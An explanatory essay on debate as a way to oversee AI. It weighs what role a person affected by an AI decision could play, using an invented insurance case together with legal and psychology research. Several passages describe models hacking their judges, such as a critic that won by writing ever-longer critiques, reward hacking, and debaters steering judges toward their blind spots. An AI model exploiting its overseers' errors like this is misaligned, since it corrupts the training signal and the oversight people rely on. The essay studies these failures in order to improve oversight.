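# Letting the affected party challenge an AI system: roles, procedures and safeguards in debate-based oversight

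## How oversight by debate works and why it assumes a neutral judge

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that people or weaker AI models use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. One of the best known is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person, a panel or another model. In the standard design, the judge is an outsider with no stake in the answer. But many decisions that organisations now hand to AI systems go against someone, such as a person refused a loan or treatment, who may know things about the case that are missing from the system's records. Whether that person's involvement improves or weakens oversight depends first on what the judge in a debate is for.

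Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. The scores are only as reliable as the people giving them, and on hard material people cannot always tell a right answer from a wrong one that reads well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a model that learns to sound truthful but may not be.

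*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, the person cannot demonstrate the task but can recognise when the robot does it well. For harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to spot, which a second model could point out. But the second model might be wrong, so the first must be able to reply, and the second must be able to respond to that reply. In debate, two equally strong models carry on this exchange in front of a judge.

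### A debate, step by step

Both models receive the same question, and each commits to an answer. In one of the 2018 examples, a person asks where to go on vacation. The first model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the second, Bob, answers Bali. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict becomes a zero-sum reward, and training adjusts both models to win more often.

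In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turned a judge's verdicts into numerical rewards. One model solved mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticised the solutions, while a weaker model acted as judge. The researchers asked the judge for a verdict eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure how often the judge was right, not to set the rewards.

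In the original design, all this happens during training, before anyone relies on the system. After training, the debate can stop at the second step, when the model gives its answer, and the judge's verdicts affect that answer only through the behavior they rewarded.

The full case for Alaska over Bali is an enormous tree of points, replies and replies to replies, but a debate can be short because it follows only one branch. Since each model steers toward the branch that most damages the other's case, the path they take is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best. A judge might be able to assess the result without being able to produce the arguments, just as an amateur can score a finished game of Go without being able to find the moves.

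Irving and his co-authors make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a fast algorithm H that returns 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Working alone, H can settle only the questions q that it can answer directly, as H(q). If one model may offer a supporting argument x, H can also settle questions where some x exists such that H(q, x) = 1. If an opponent may then reply, the test becomes stricter and more informative, and there must be an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the test. If the number of rounds may grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, perfect play lets the same H settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount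 of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since nobody expects real models to play perfectly. But it shows the kind of judge the theory assumes. H takes a question and some arguments as input, and the formula has no term for who the judge is or what the judge would gain from a particular answer.

### Why lying should lose

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A game the researchers tried informally among themselves illustrates the reasoning. Two people can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Each may reveal a single pixel to the judge. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot concede this, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be more green above or below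 it, and Bob has to invent another explanation. A liar has to stay consistent with the surrounding facts wherever the opponent challenges the lie, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it to the judge.

If the claim holds, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could do better by lying while the other stayed honest. The researchers left the claim to be tested by experiment, and their own evidence was slight. In the one formal test they reported, the judge was an image classifier, with no opinions about digits and no stake in the answer, that had to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when two programs picked them, one arguing for the true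 digit and one for a false digit it had named in advance.

The programs were also evenly matched, which the argument requires. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Training avoids this problem by having a model debate itself. A human challenging a model would have no guarantee of an even match.

### What the judge has to supply

A human judge must be able to follow the exchange and willing to abandon a first opinion when the arguments go against it. Irving and colleagues doubted both. They worried most about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge happens to believe. Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both models accept but the judge does not, in which case Alice wins. Their suggested remedies included a majority vote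 of several randomly chosen judges, extra weight for people who judge well, and training.

A 2025 sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers how much judge error debate can tolerate. It argues that random mistakes should average out over the course of training but systematic ones will not, because a model can learn to rely on them. A related post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states one candidate assumption about judge error precisely. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows in advance which ones. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) explains that systematic errors matter so much because two matched debaters can steer the argument toward the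 judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only if its members do not share them.

Winning by exploiting a judge's errors and not by being right is called judge hacking, and it is easy to provoke. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, before they limited the length of critiques, the critic learned to write at great length and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured long answers. (Debate has other weaknesses, such as the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that nobody in the debate can locate, but those do not depend on whose side the judge is on.)

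A stake is what a participant gains or loses by the verdict, whatever the truth is. It differs from a mistaken belief, and a person can have a large stake in a question without holding any opinion on it, or the reverse. The remedies proposed in 2018 address belief. Practice at spotting bad arguments does not make a treatment matter less to the person who needs it, and a vote among randomly chosen judges is reassuring partly because few of them will care who wins. A judge with a stake would err toward their own interest, which a designer could anticipate, whereas the ε assumption supposes that errors are hidden. This may make the errors easier to correct than an unknown bias, but it may equally be a reason not to let such a person judge.

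The institute's sketch avoids the problem by covering only a system that helps with AI research inside a company, leaving out questions that involve value judgements, and keeping to topics where its writers expect people to have less systematic bias. A dispute over someone's medical care would be hard to fit within those limits.

### The New York University experiment

The first clear evidence that debate helps people on realistic material came from Michael and colleagues, who ran 413 sessions at New York University in 2023. Debaters could read a short science fiction story, about 28,000 characters long on average, while the judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, and the short verbatim quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Hiding the story from the judge simulated the gap in knowledge between a strong AI system and its overseer. For the same reason, the main sessions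 used skilled people instead of models, with 12 of the 19 participants coming from the university's debate team.

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability placed on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped after the first round with 50% on each answer scored −1, while one who was certain of the correct answer scored close to 0. Judges therefore do best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe and stopping when they expect to learn little from another round.

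Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model usually argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In their study, a person often played the model's part. The consultant defended the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, with no opponent to contradict them. The researchers meant this as a worst case of ordinary feedback training, in which the single expert may be trying to mislead the person scoring it.

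Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. The gap is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the conditions were not perfectly controlled. The researchers added consultancy only in June, four months into data collection, and the mix of participants changed over time. Debate's advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was bad at defending wrong answers, so it misled judges less than people did when no one argued against it.

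In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent would have had every reason to produce it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in a third the judge stopped too soon. The consultancy figure is the most relevant to affected parties, because a patient or a job applicant often has such key evidence and wants it heard, at least when it is favourable.

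These judges had little reason to favour either side. In 91% of the debates, their opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%, because people rarely have prior views about what happens in an obscure short story. The university paid them by the hour regardless of their accuracy, and the only prize was a place on a leaderboard that ranked them by it. Michael and colleagues say that they did not test judges with strong existing views, and that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions.

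Results since then have been mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that model judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. Debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone only where the judge could not see the source text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured a gain over consultancy in three of five pairings of models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate but did little for most of the weaker models tested.

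### The person who asks and the person it is about

An affected party is a person or group whose interests an AI output helps or harms. This is often somebody other than the user. The two are easy to confuse because they are the same person in many examples, such as when someone who asks where to go on vacation is also the one who will be stuck at home without a passport. They are different people in another example from the 2018 paper, where an employer asks, "Should we interview Eve?" Two models with her résumé and links to her past work argue the question, and a judge decides. Eve has the most at stake but takes no part in the debate.

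Discussions of how debate might work in practice tend to focus on the user. Michael and colleagues consider a debate system that answers real queries, and suggest that it should resolve ambiguity by considering the judge's situation, values and reasons for asking. They worry that debaters might manipulate the judge into an answer against the judge's interests. Here the judge is also the person asking, and third parties come in only through a mention of broader moral norms. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a working system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is the structure of consultancy. Eve's recruiter, reading a model's recommendation not to interview her, is in this position, in which the New York judges did worse.

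No published experiment appears to have put a person with a real stake into an AI debate, as judge, debater or witness. Two of the closest looked at judges' prior beliefs instead. Carro and colleagues grouped judges by their existing beliefs about scientific and technological topics, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used judges with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid judges an extra 50 cents for identifying the true culprit in a detective story, which rewards accuracy but gives the judge no reason to prefer one suspect over another. Evidence on how people argue and judge when the outcome affects them has to come mainly from courts and appeals against ordinary administrative decisions, and it may not fully apply to AI debate.

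In an invented case, a health insurer uses a model to decide requests for rehabilitation care, such as supervised therapy after a stroke. The model refuses 1,000 patients. In 200 of those cases the refusal is wrong, because the patient needs the care and the policy covers it. One of these 200 patients disputes the refusal.

The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for its outputs. The patient is an affected party and becomes a challenger by disputing the output. Reversing the refusal on review is called overturning it. Other affected parties are less directly involved, including the other refused patients and the policyholders whose premiums pay for the care. In a standard debate, one model would argue that the policy covers this patient's therapy and another that it does not, before a judge who might be an outside doctor or a third model. The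 patient would have no part in the debate, even though only they know that the file overstates how far they can walk.

Nobody in this example knows the figure of 200. The insurer sees 1,000 refusals that look much alike. The patient sees only one and is right to dispute it, but a patient whose refusal was correct would want the care just as badly and might dispute the decision with the same conviction.

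## Choosing a role: judge, opponent, witness or initiator of a review

Even when the strength of people's objections does not show which challenges are good, a scheme's designers can still choose how much of the dispute those people control. The refused patient could act as judge and rule on the refusal. As an opponent, they would argue against it, alone or with a model's help, while someone else ruled. As a witness, they would answer questions about what they know, such as how far they can walk, but take no part in the argument. As the initiator of a review, they would only request one and leave the evidence and verdict to others.

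These roles give a party different amounts of decision control and process control. Decision control is control over the verdict, and process control is control over what evidence and argument the judge hears. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker set out the distinction in a 1978 article, which Sevier (2020) reviews in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*. Thibaut and Walker counted the investigation before a hearing as part of process control, so a party who may speak but may not look for evidence has only partial process control.

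| Role | Control over the verdict | Control over evidence and argument |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Full | Asks questions and decides when to stop |
| Opponent | None | Chooses what to look for, what to present and what to attack |
| Witness | None | Supplies facts, mostly in answer to other people's questions |
| Initiator | None | None, beyond picking the case and perhaps giving a reason |

MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, sorts familiar procedures the same way. Two parties who bargain keep control over both the process and the outcome. In mediation, they give up some process control but can still reject the result. In an adversarial procedure, the parties present the evidence and a judge decides, so they give up only control over the outcome. In the purest judge-led procedure, the judge also directs the search for evidence, so they give up both. An opponent in an AI debate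 would therefore have roughly the same control as a party to an English or American lawsuit.

One person can hold several of these roles. An opponent will often have initiated the review and may also testify in it. But the law has long resisted letting a party judge their own case.

### The rule against judging one's own case

Lawyers call the rule that no one should be judge in their own case *nemo iudex in sua causa*. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) cites its classic statement in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. An older Roman code seems to have derived the rule from a ban on people testifying for themselves, which would exclude the patient even as a witness.

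Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule in *Leviathan* (1651). The first is accuracy, because people generally act for their own benefit and so a party is likely to judge badly. The second is equality, because even a party who judged perfectly would have no better claim to the job than the other side, so admitting one means admitting both. Proof that a particular patient is scrupulously honest would resolve only the concern about accuracy.

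English courts have applied the rule without asking whether the judge's interest had any effect. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, upheld a judgment in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the House of Lords held that his shareholding disqualified him, although Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose it had influenced him "in the remotest degree". The House later set aside one of its own rulings in the case of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet because of Lord Hoffmann's part in it. According to The Independent's law report, nobody alleged that Hoffmann was actually biased. *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) describes how Australian courts, by contrast, gave up automatic disqualification for financial interests and now apply a single test to every claim of bias.

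Vermeule considers the rule that no one should judge their own case a half-truth. Many American legislatures set their own members' salaries, and federal judges rule on requests that they step aside for bias. Sometimes no neutral judge is available, or one would cost too much. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, for instance, players call their own lines because referees are expensive. Neutral judges may also know less, since the people who know most about a matter are often the ones with something to gain from it. Vermeule advises comparing the biases of all the available judges before rejecting any of them.

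In the insurance example, that comparison has to include the insurer. If its own staff hear the appeal, the insurer is judging its own case, because it pays for the therapy when the patient wins. Making the patient the judge instead would bias the decision in the patient's favor.

### How a stake moves the verdict

A small model shows how much a stake can matter. Let q be the probability, given everything the judge has heard, that the refusal was wrong. Suppose that either error costs the judge 1, whether it is overturning a correct refusal or upholding a wrong one. Suppose also that the judge gains s from overturning, whatever the truth is. Upholding then has an expected payoff of −q, and overturning has an expected payoff of s − (1 − q). The judge overturns when

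s − (1 − q) > −q, or equivalently q > (1 − s)/2.

A neutral judge, with s = 0, overturns the refusal when it is more likely wrong than right. At s = 0.6, the judge overturns it when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 0.2. At s = 1, any chance of error is enough, and above 1 the judge overturns even a refusal that is certainly correct.

A stake below 1 does damage only in middling cases. A judge with s = 0.6 agrees with a neutral judge whenever q is below 0.2 or above 0.5. At q = 0.3, the neutral judge upholds and is wrong three times in ten, while the interested judge overturns and is wrong seven times in ten. Very small stakes hardly matter. At s = 0.02 the threshold is 0.49, close to the neutral judge's 0.5, which supports the Australian approach when a judge's interest amounts to a few pence on a premium.

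A patient's stake in their own care is unlikely to be that small. In the example, 200 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, so a judge who knew only that rate would start from q = 0.2. With s = 0.7 the threshold is 0.15, so the judge would overturn all 1,000 refusals without reading any of the files, correcting 200 errors but making 800 new ones. A neutral judge who upheld them all would make 200 errors.

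The model makes the interested judge look better by assuming that q is an honest estimate. Needing the therapy lowers the judge's threshold, but it may also lead them to read the evidence more favourably, which would raise q. Vermeule observes that self-serving bias affects tennis players' line calls even when the players are trying to cooperate.

A neutral judge can also have a low threshold. If wrongly withholding stroke therapy did four times as much harm as wrongly paying for it, a neutral judge would overturn whenever 4q > 1 − q, which again gives a threshold of 0.2. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell this judge from one with s = 0.6. But a deployer or regulator can set the weight on each error as a policy, announce it in advance and apply it to everyone. A judge's stake, s, is hard to cancel with, say, a fixed penalty for overturning, because it differs from patient to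 patient and nobody but the patient can observe it.

### The same stake in an opponent

Someone else applies the threshold, so an opponent's stake cannot lower it, but the stake does affect how hard the opponent looks for errors. Suppose that a day spent collecting physiotherapy records would raise the chance of overturning a wrong refusal by 0.5. To a patient with s = 0.6, the search is worth 0.3, so they will do it if they value the day at less than that. An outsider with s = 0 would need a fee or a sense of duty. Vermeule likewise argues that, in institutions, people with a stake in a decision have the greatest incentive to gather information about it. The patient already has this incentive, whereas standard debate has to create it by rewarding a model for winning.

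The incentive is useful only if the judge is reasonably accurate. If the refusal was correct and the judge can recognise this, the same day's work might raise the chance of overturning it by only 0.05, which would make the work worth 0.03 and probably not worth doing. If the judge is easily fooled, the stake rewards misleading arguments as readily as sound ones. A challenger also gains by leaving out a record that shows them walking well, so somebody else needs a reason to find it.

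The patient's stake does less harm in the more limited roles. A witness can slant an answer, but others can question it and compare it with records. An initiator with a hopeless case wastes a reviewer's time, which is a serious problem when many people do it, but the request alone does not produce a wrong verdict. But the more limited roles also make less use of what the patient could contribute. An initiator who is not allowed to explain the request cannot point out that the file overstates how far they can walk.

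Letting challengers choose their own role creates a further problem, because the strength of people's cases seems to affect how much control they want. *Procedure* (LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, 1976) describes an earlier experiment that gave some participants stronger evidence than others. Those with the stronger evidence were more willing to let a third party control the evidence and the verdict, while those with the weaker evidence wanted to minimize that control. If patients behaved the same way, letting them choose would tend to give the most power to those with the weakest cases. Assigning every patient the same role would avoid this problem.

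Both groups ranked an adversarial procedure first of five and bargaining, which has no outside decider, last. Participants who did not know whether the evidence favoured them preferred procedures they thought helped the weaker side while giving both sides access to the process. A designer who cannot yet tell which patients are right is in much the same position as those participants.

### Questions that the patient should settle

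The best reason to make the affected party a judge is that some questions have no better judge. A patient knows whether they want therapy at home or in a clinic, and whether walking again is worth months of painful exercise to them, while an outside doctor would have to guess.

Thibaut and Walker offer a precedent for dividing a dispute. They separated cognitive conflicts, in which everyone benefits from finding the correct answer, from conflicts of interest, in which any outcome that helps one party hurts another. They thought a judge-led procedure best suited cognitive conflicts, and their model was scientific questions. They recommended an adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, among which they counted lawsuits. For the few disputes that mixed the two, they proposed two stages, one for questions of truth and one for questions of justice, each with its own procedure.

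MacCoun finds the dichotomy between truth and justice hard to sustain in practice, and Sevier's experiments showed that the public sees some legal cases, such as whodunit murders, as far more about truth than about justice. The insurance dispute involves both. The patient and the insurer want opposite outcomes, but whether the patient needs the care has a correct answer. A designer can still split the dispute without sorting every question into truth or justice.

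One way to choose the patient's role is to list the conditions for the insurer to pay and ask, for each one, who knows best and what would happen if the patient's word settled it. Suppose the insurer pays if the patient needs the therapy, the policy covers it and the patient wants it. The patient can safely settle whether they want it. If they say no, the matter ends, and if they say yes, the other two conditions must still be met, so a patient with a stake in the outcome cannot win the case just by saying yes.

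Pain is a harder case because the patient is the best authority on it. But if the policy pays for anyone whose pain exceeds seven on a ten-point scale, letting the patient settle the score would in effect make them the judge of the claim. On a question like that, the patient should be a witness, whose account the judge takes very seriously but can compare with the medical notes. There is even less reason to take either side's word for how far the patient can walk, because a therapist can measure it.

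A question that looks medical can also involve values. Whether a patient "needs" therapy may depend on whether the aim is to walk unaided or to get dressed without help. The patient could choose the aim, and an outside doctor could then decide whether the therapy is likely to achieve it. It would help to record the patient's choice before anyone works out which aim the policy covers, since coverage would then influence the choice too.

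### Why people value being heard

People also care about their role for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, LaTour (1978) put 99 male undergraduates who believed they were innocent through a mock trial under one of four procedures. The simplest used a single investigator. The others built on it by adding first a second attorney, then an attorney on the defendant's side, and finally the defendant's right to choose that attorney. Defendants were significantly more satisfied than under the single investigator only when all three features were present, and this also held for their satisfaction with guilty verdicts. Only the number of attorneys significantly affected how the 124 observers rated the procedure.

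If this carries over to AI, an insurer that added a second, neutral model to check its refusals for errors might reassure the public without satisfying patients, who might want a model of their own choosing on their side. A mock trial with psychology students is weak evidence for this, and the comparison is untested.

Later experiments suggest that Thibaut and Walker were only partly right that people value process control because it improves their chances of a good result. In *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983) placed 119 students in what seemed to be a conflict with another student. The students rated procedures as fairer when they had more process control, whether or not the decision was binding.

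MacCoun describes a sharper test from 1990, in which an experimenter set students' workloads. Some students could comment before the decision, some could comment only after the experimenter had said it was final, and others could not comment at all. Those who commented beforehand gave the procedure the highest fairness ratings, but those who commented afterward still rated it as fairer than the students who could not comment did. The dominant explanation, from the psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, is that people take a respectful hearing as a sign that they have standing in the group.

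Demand for hearings can be higher than the people who provide them expect. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced non-binding arbitration for small car accident claims, hoping to relieve its courts. Few of these cases had been going to trial anyway, and the share that settled privately fell from 92% to 45% as people chose a hearing instead. In surveys, they rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning.

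Whether people also want control over the verdict is less clear. LaTour and colleagues report that participants in their earlier studies consistently preferred a third party to decide. Welsh, in *Disputants' Decision Control in Court-Connected Mediation*, thinks a similar claim about real litigants is open to challenge. According to MacCoun, people often prefer to keep control of the decision when they have strong bargaining power or when a fight would damage a relationship they need. A stroke patient facing an insurer has little bargaining power, so on this evidence would probably want an outsider to decide.

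MacCoun also warns that the desire to be heard leaves people open to manipulation. If comments that change nothing make a decision seem fairer, an organisation can offer a hearing instead of a better decision. An insurance executive once asked him and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims. An insurer could give every refused patient a courteous conversation with a chatbot and uphold every refusal. Complaints might well fall, but the 200 patients who were wrongly refused would still go without care.

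A satisfaction survey would be a poor way to detect this, especially after the verdict. MacCoun cites research in which people judged procedures beforehand by their likely results and afterwards by how well they had been treated. A better test would be for the insurer to give the same files to two sets of reviewers and let only one set see what the patients had said. If the two sets almost always reached the same verdicts, even when patients had supplied new facts, the hearing would be having little effect on the outcome.

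### Who counts as affected

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 real disputes over AI systems and found four kinds of challenger. Individuals usually acted when they had suffered a tangible loss, such as an unfair grade. Public-interest groups supported them, or acted for whole populations when the harm was widely spread or hard to attribute. Unions, professional bodies and employees often objected before any immediate harm occurred. Regulators sometimes acted as challengers when gaps in the law or in their jurisdiction limited their usual powers.

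Groups can notice patterns that no individual could. A stroke charity that collects a hundred refusals might discover that the model turns down nearly everyone who lives alone. The charity could ask for a review of all those refusals, or argue against them as an opponent. It would be a poor witness to any one patient's pain, and it should not decide what each patient wants. It may also have interests of its own, such as a campaign it wants to win.

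Pi and colleagues included only disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, so we can learn little from their sample about people who never complain, including those who cannot. A person who has lost their speech after a stroke depends on someone else to act, as does a child or an unconscious patient.

Some roles are easier to delegate than others. A nurse can ask for a review on a patient's behalf with little risk, and a trained advocate may argue better than the patient would. Testimony is harder to delegate, because a daughter can describe how her father walks but not how much it hurts him. Deciding what the patient wants is the hardest, because a representative has to guess and may have a stake in the answer, as when a relative would otherwise have to provide the care at home. It would be sensible to check for such a stake before accepting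 the representative's answer as the patient's own. The insurer could also review every refusal, without waiting for a request, when it has a record that the patient cannot communicate.

Affected parties can also want opposite things. Policyholders gain if the refusal stands, and so may another patient who is waiting for the same therapist. Hobbes's argument from equality would let both sides judge, but in the model that does not produce a neutral verdict. A judge with s = 0.6 has a threshold of 0.2, and one with s = −0.6 has a threshold of 0.8. The joint threshold is 0.8 if both must agree to overturn the refusal, and 0.2 if either can overturn it alone.

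Vermeule discusses the idea that opposing biases can imitate impartiality. In tennis, for example, each player calls the balls on their own side and has to expect retaliation for cheating. This tends to break down late in the match, when there is less play left in which to retaliate. A patient disputing a single refusal may never face the insurer again, and so may have no chance to retaliate. Opposed stakes are more useful when two opponents argue before a neutral judge, because each has a reason to find what the other leaves out.

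That still requires both sides to take part. If a course of therapy costs $20,000 and the insurer spreads the cost over 100,000 policyholders, each of them loses 20 cents, and none will take the time to oppose the claim. The insurer has its own reasons to save the money, even if it says it speaks for them. A designer who wanted the policyholders' side argued separately would have to appoint someone to argue it and make sure that person's pay did not depend on how many refusals were upheld.

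## How debates turn out when the judge already leans to one side

Even a well-argued debate achieves little if the judge has effectively decided before it starts. An outside doctor who reviews the insurer's refusals gains nothing from the verdict, but may lean towards the insurer after twenty years of watching similar patients recover without rehabilitation. A patient acting as judge would lean the other way because they want the therapy. Researchers have tested AI debates on judges who, like the doctor, have prior beliefs but no stake in the outcome. For judges with a stake, we have to infer the effect from those experiments and from psychology.

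The doctor's lean is a prior belief, an estimate of the answer that someone holds before hearing the case. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists such priors, limited attention and moral blind spots as ways people introduce systematic errors into a training signal. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the refusal was wrong by a factor that reflects how strongly it supports that conclusion. Suppose the doctor starts at odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A poor result on a walking test, six times as likely for a patient who needs therapy as for one who does not, raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises the probability to 80%. A colleague who started at 50% would reach 97% on the same evidence, and both doctors would now overturn the refusal.

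A stake differs from a mistaken belief because no evidence bears on it. A good result on the walking test might convince the patient that the refusal was correct, but they would still want the therapy. In a single case, it can be impossible to tell the two apart. In the earlier model, a judge with a stake of 0.6 overturns the refusal once the odds that it was wrong exceed 1 to 4, just as a neutral judge would after starting with odds four times too high. But if both judges learn how twenty of their past verdicts turned out, the one with the mistaken belief has a reason to change it, while the one with the stake still wants the same result.

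### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Two experiments sorted people by their existing beliefs and then compared debate with consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Each judge first marked a claim, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with surgical ones, as true or false. The judge then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters, who could cite references, or a single GPT-4o consultant with an even chance of arguing for the right answer, and answered again after three rounds. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

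Carro and colleagues picked less familiar subjects, such as mirror life and exascale computing. They sorted people by whether they held a correct general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist, and then asked about a narrower claim on the same topic. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers divided the 507 participants among five procedures, so the basic comparison includes only 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful.

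| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Correct general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Mistaken general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

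Debate helped the COVID-19 skeptics about as much as it helped the other judges. But the skeptics also improved with a consultant, so debate's advantage over consultancy in that group was only 4.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Among mainstream judges the advantage was 15.2 points, about half of it because consultants made their judgments worse. In the 76 sessions where a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Skeptics in the same position did so 60.9% of the time. People who distrust official accounts may also be harder for an AI to persuade.

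The COVID-19 study is a weaker test of biased judging than it appears, because skeptics started out nearly as accurate as mainstream judges. Their general views can therefore have had little effect on how they judged these particular claims. The judges' initial confidence is more informative, because debate corrected them 61.5% of the time when they started out wrong but unsure, but only 33.3% of the time when they started out wrong and highly confident. Consultancy corrected the highly confident judges somewhat more often, though that difference could be chance.

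Carro and colleagues tested judges with a much stronger lean. Those who held a mistaken general belief were right only 20% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, 28.9% had switched to the right answer and 4.4% had switched away from it. This is encouraging, but 25 of the 45 were still wrong, and the gain was not statistically significant in this group alone. The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. The people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and the 8.9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily arise by chance with so few people.

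Models responded to debate differently from people. When Carro and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.8% before debate to 90.4% after it. With Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, it fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also told Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt a mistaken general belief, and its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, an instruction imitates a belief poorly, and the model may have found this one contradictory because it said both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if given strong reasons. Still, a deployer who has shown that debate corrects its human reviewers would have to test a model judge separately.

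### Reviewers who expect the system to be right

A reviewer at the insurer may have no opinion about stroke therapy but know that 800 of every 1,000 refusals are correct. That is also a prior belief, and although it is accurate, it favours the deployer in every case.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges who already lean to one side. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answers.

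The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a checklist written by the model, but it did not improve their accuracy. After the research, both halves were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as the main group. These ten are too few to prove much, but the best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

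Bayes' rule explains why participants trusted the model at the start, but it less easily explains why research increased their trust in wrong answers. Good evidence should, on average, lower confidence in a wrong answer. Some of what they found online may have been misleading, since these questions were hard enough that the model got them wrong. But Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already thinks. Participants may have found support for one claim in the model's explanation and taken it as support for the whole answer.

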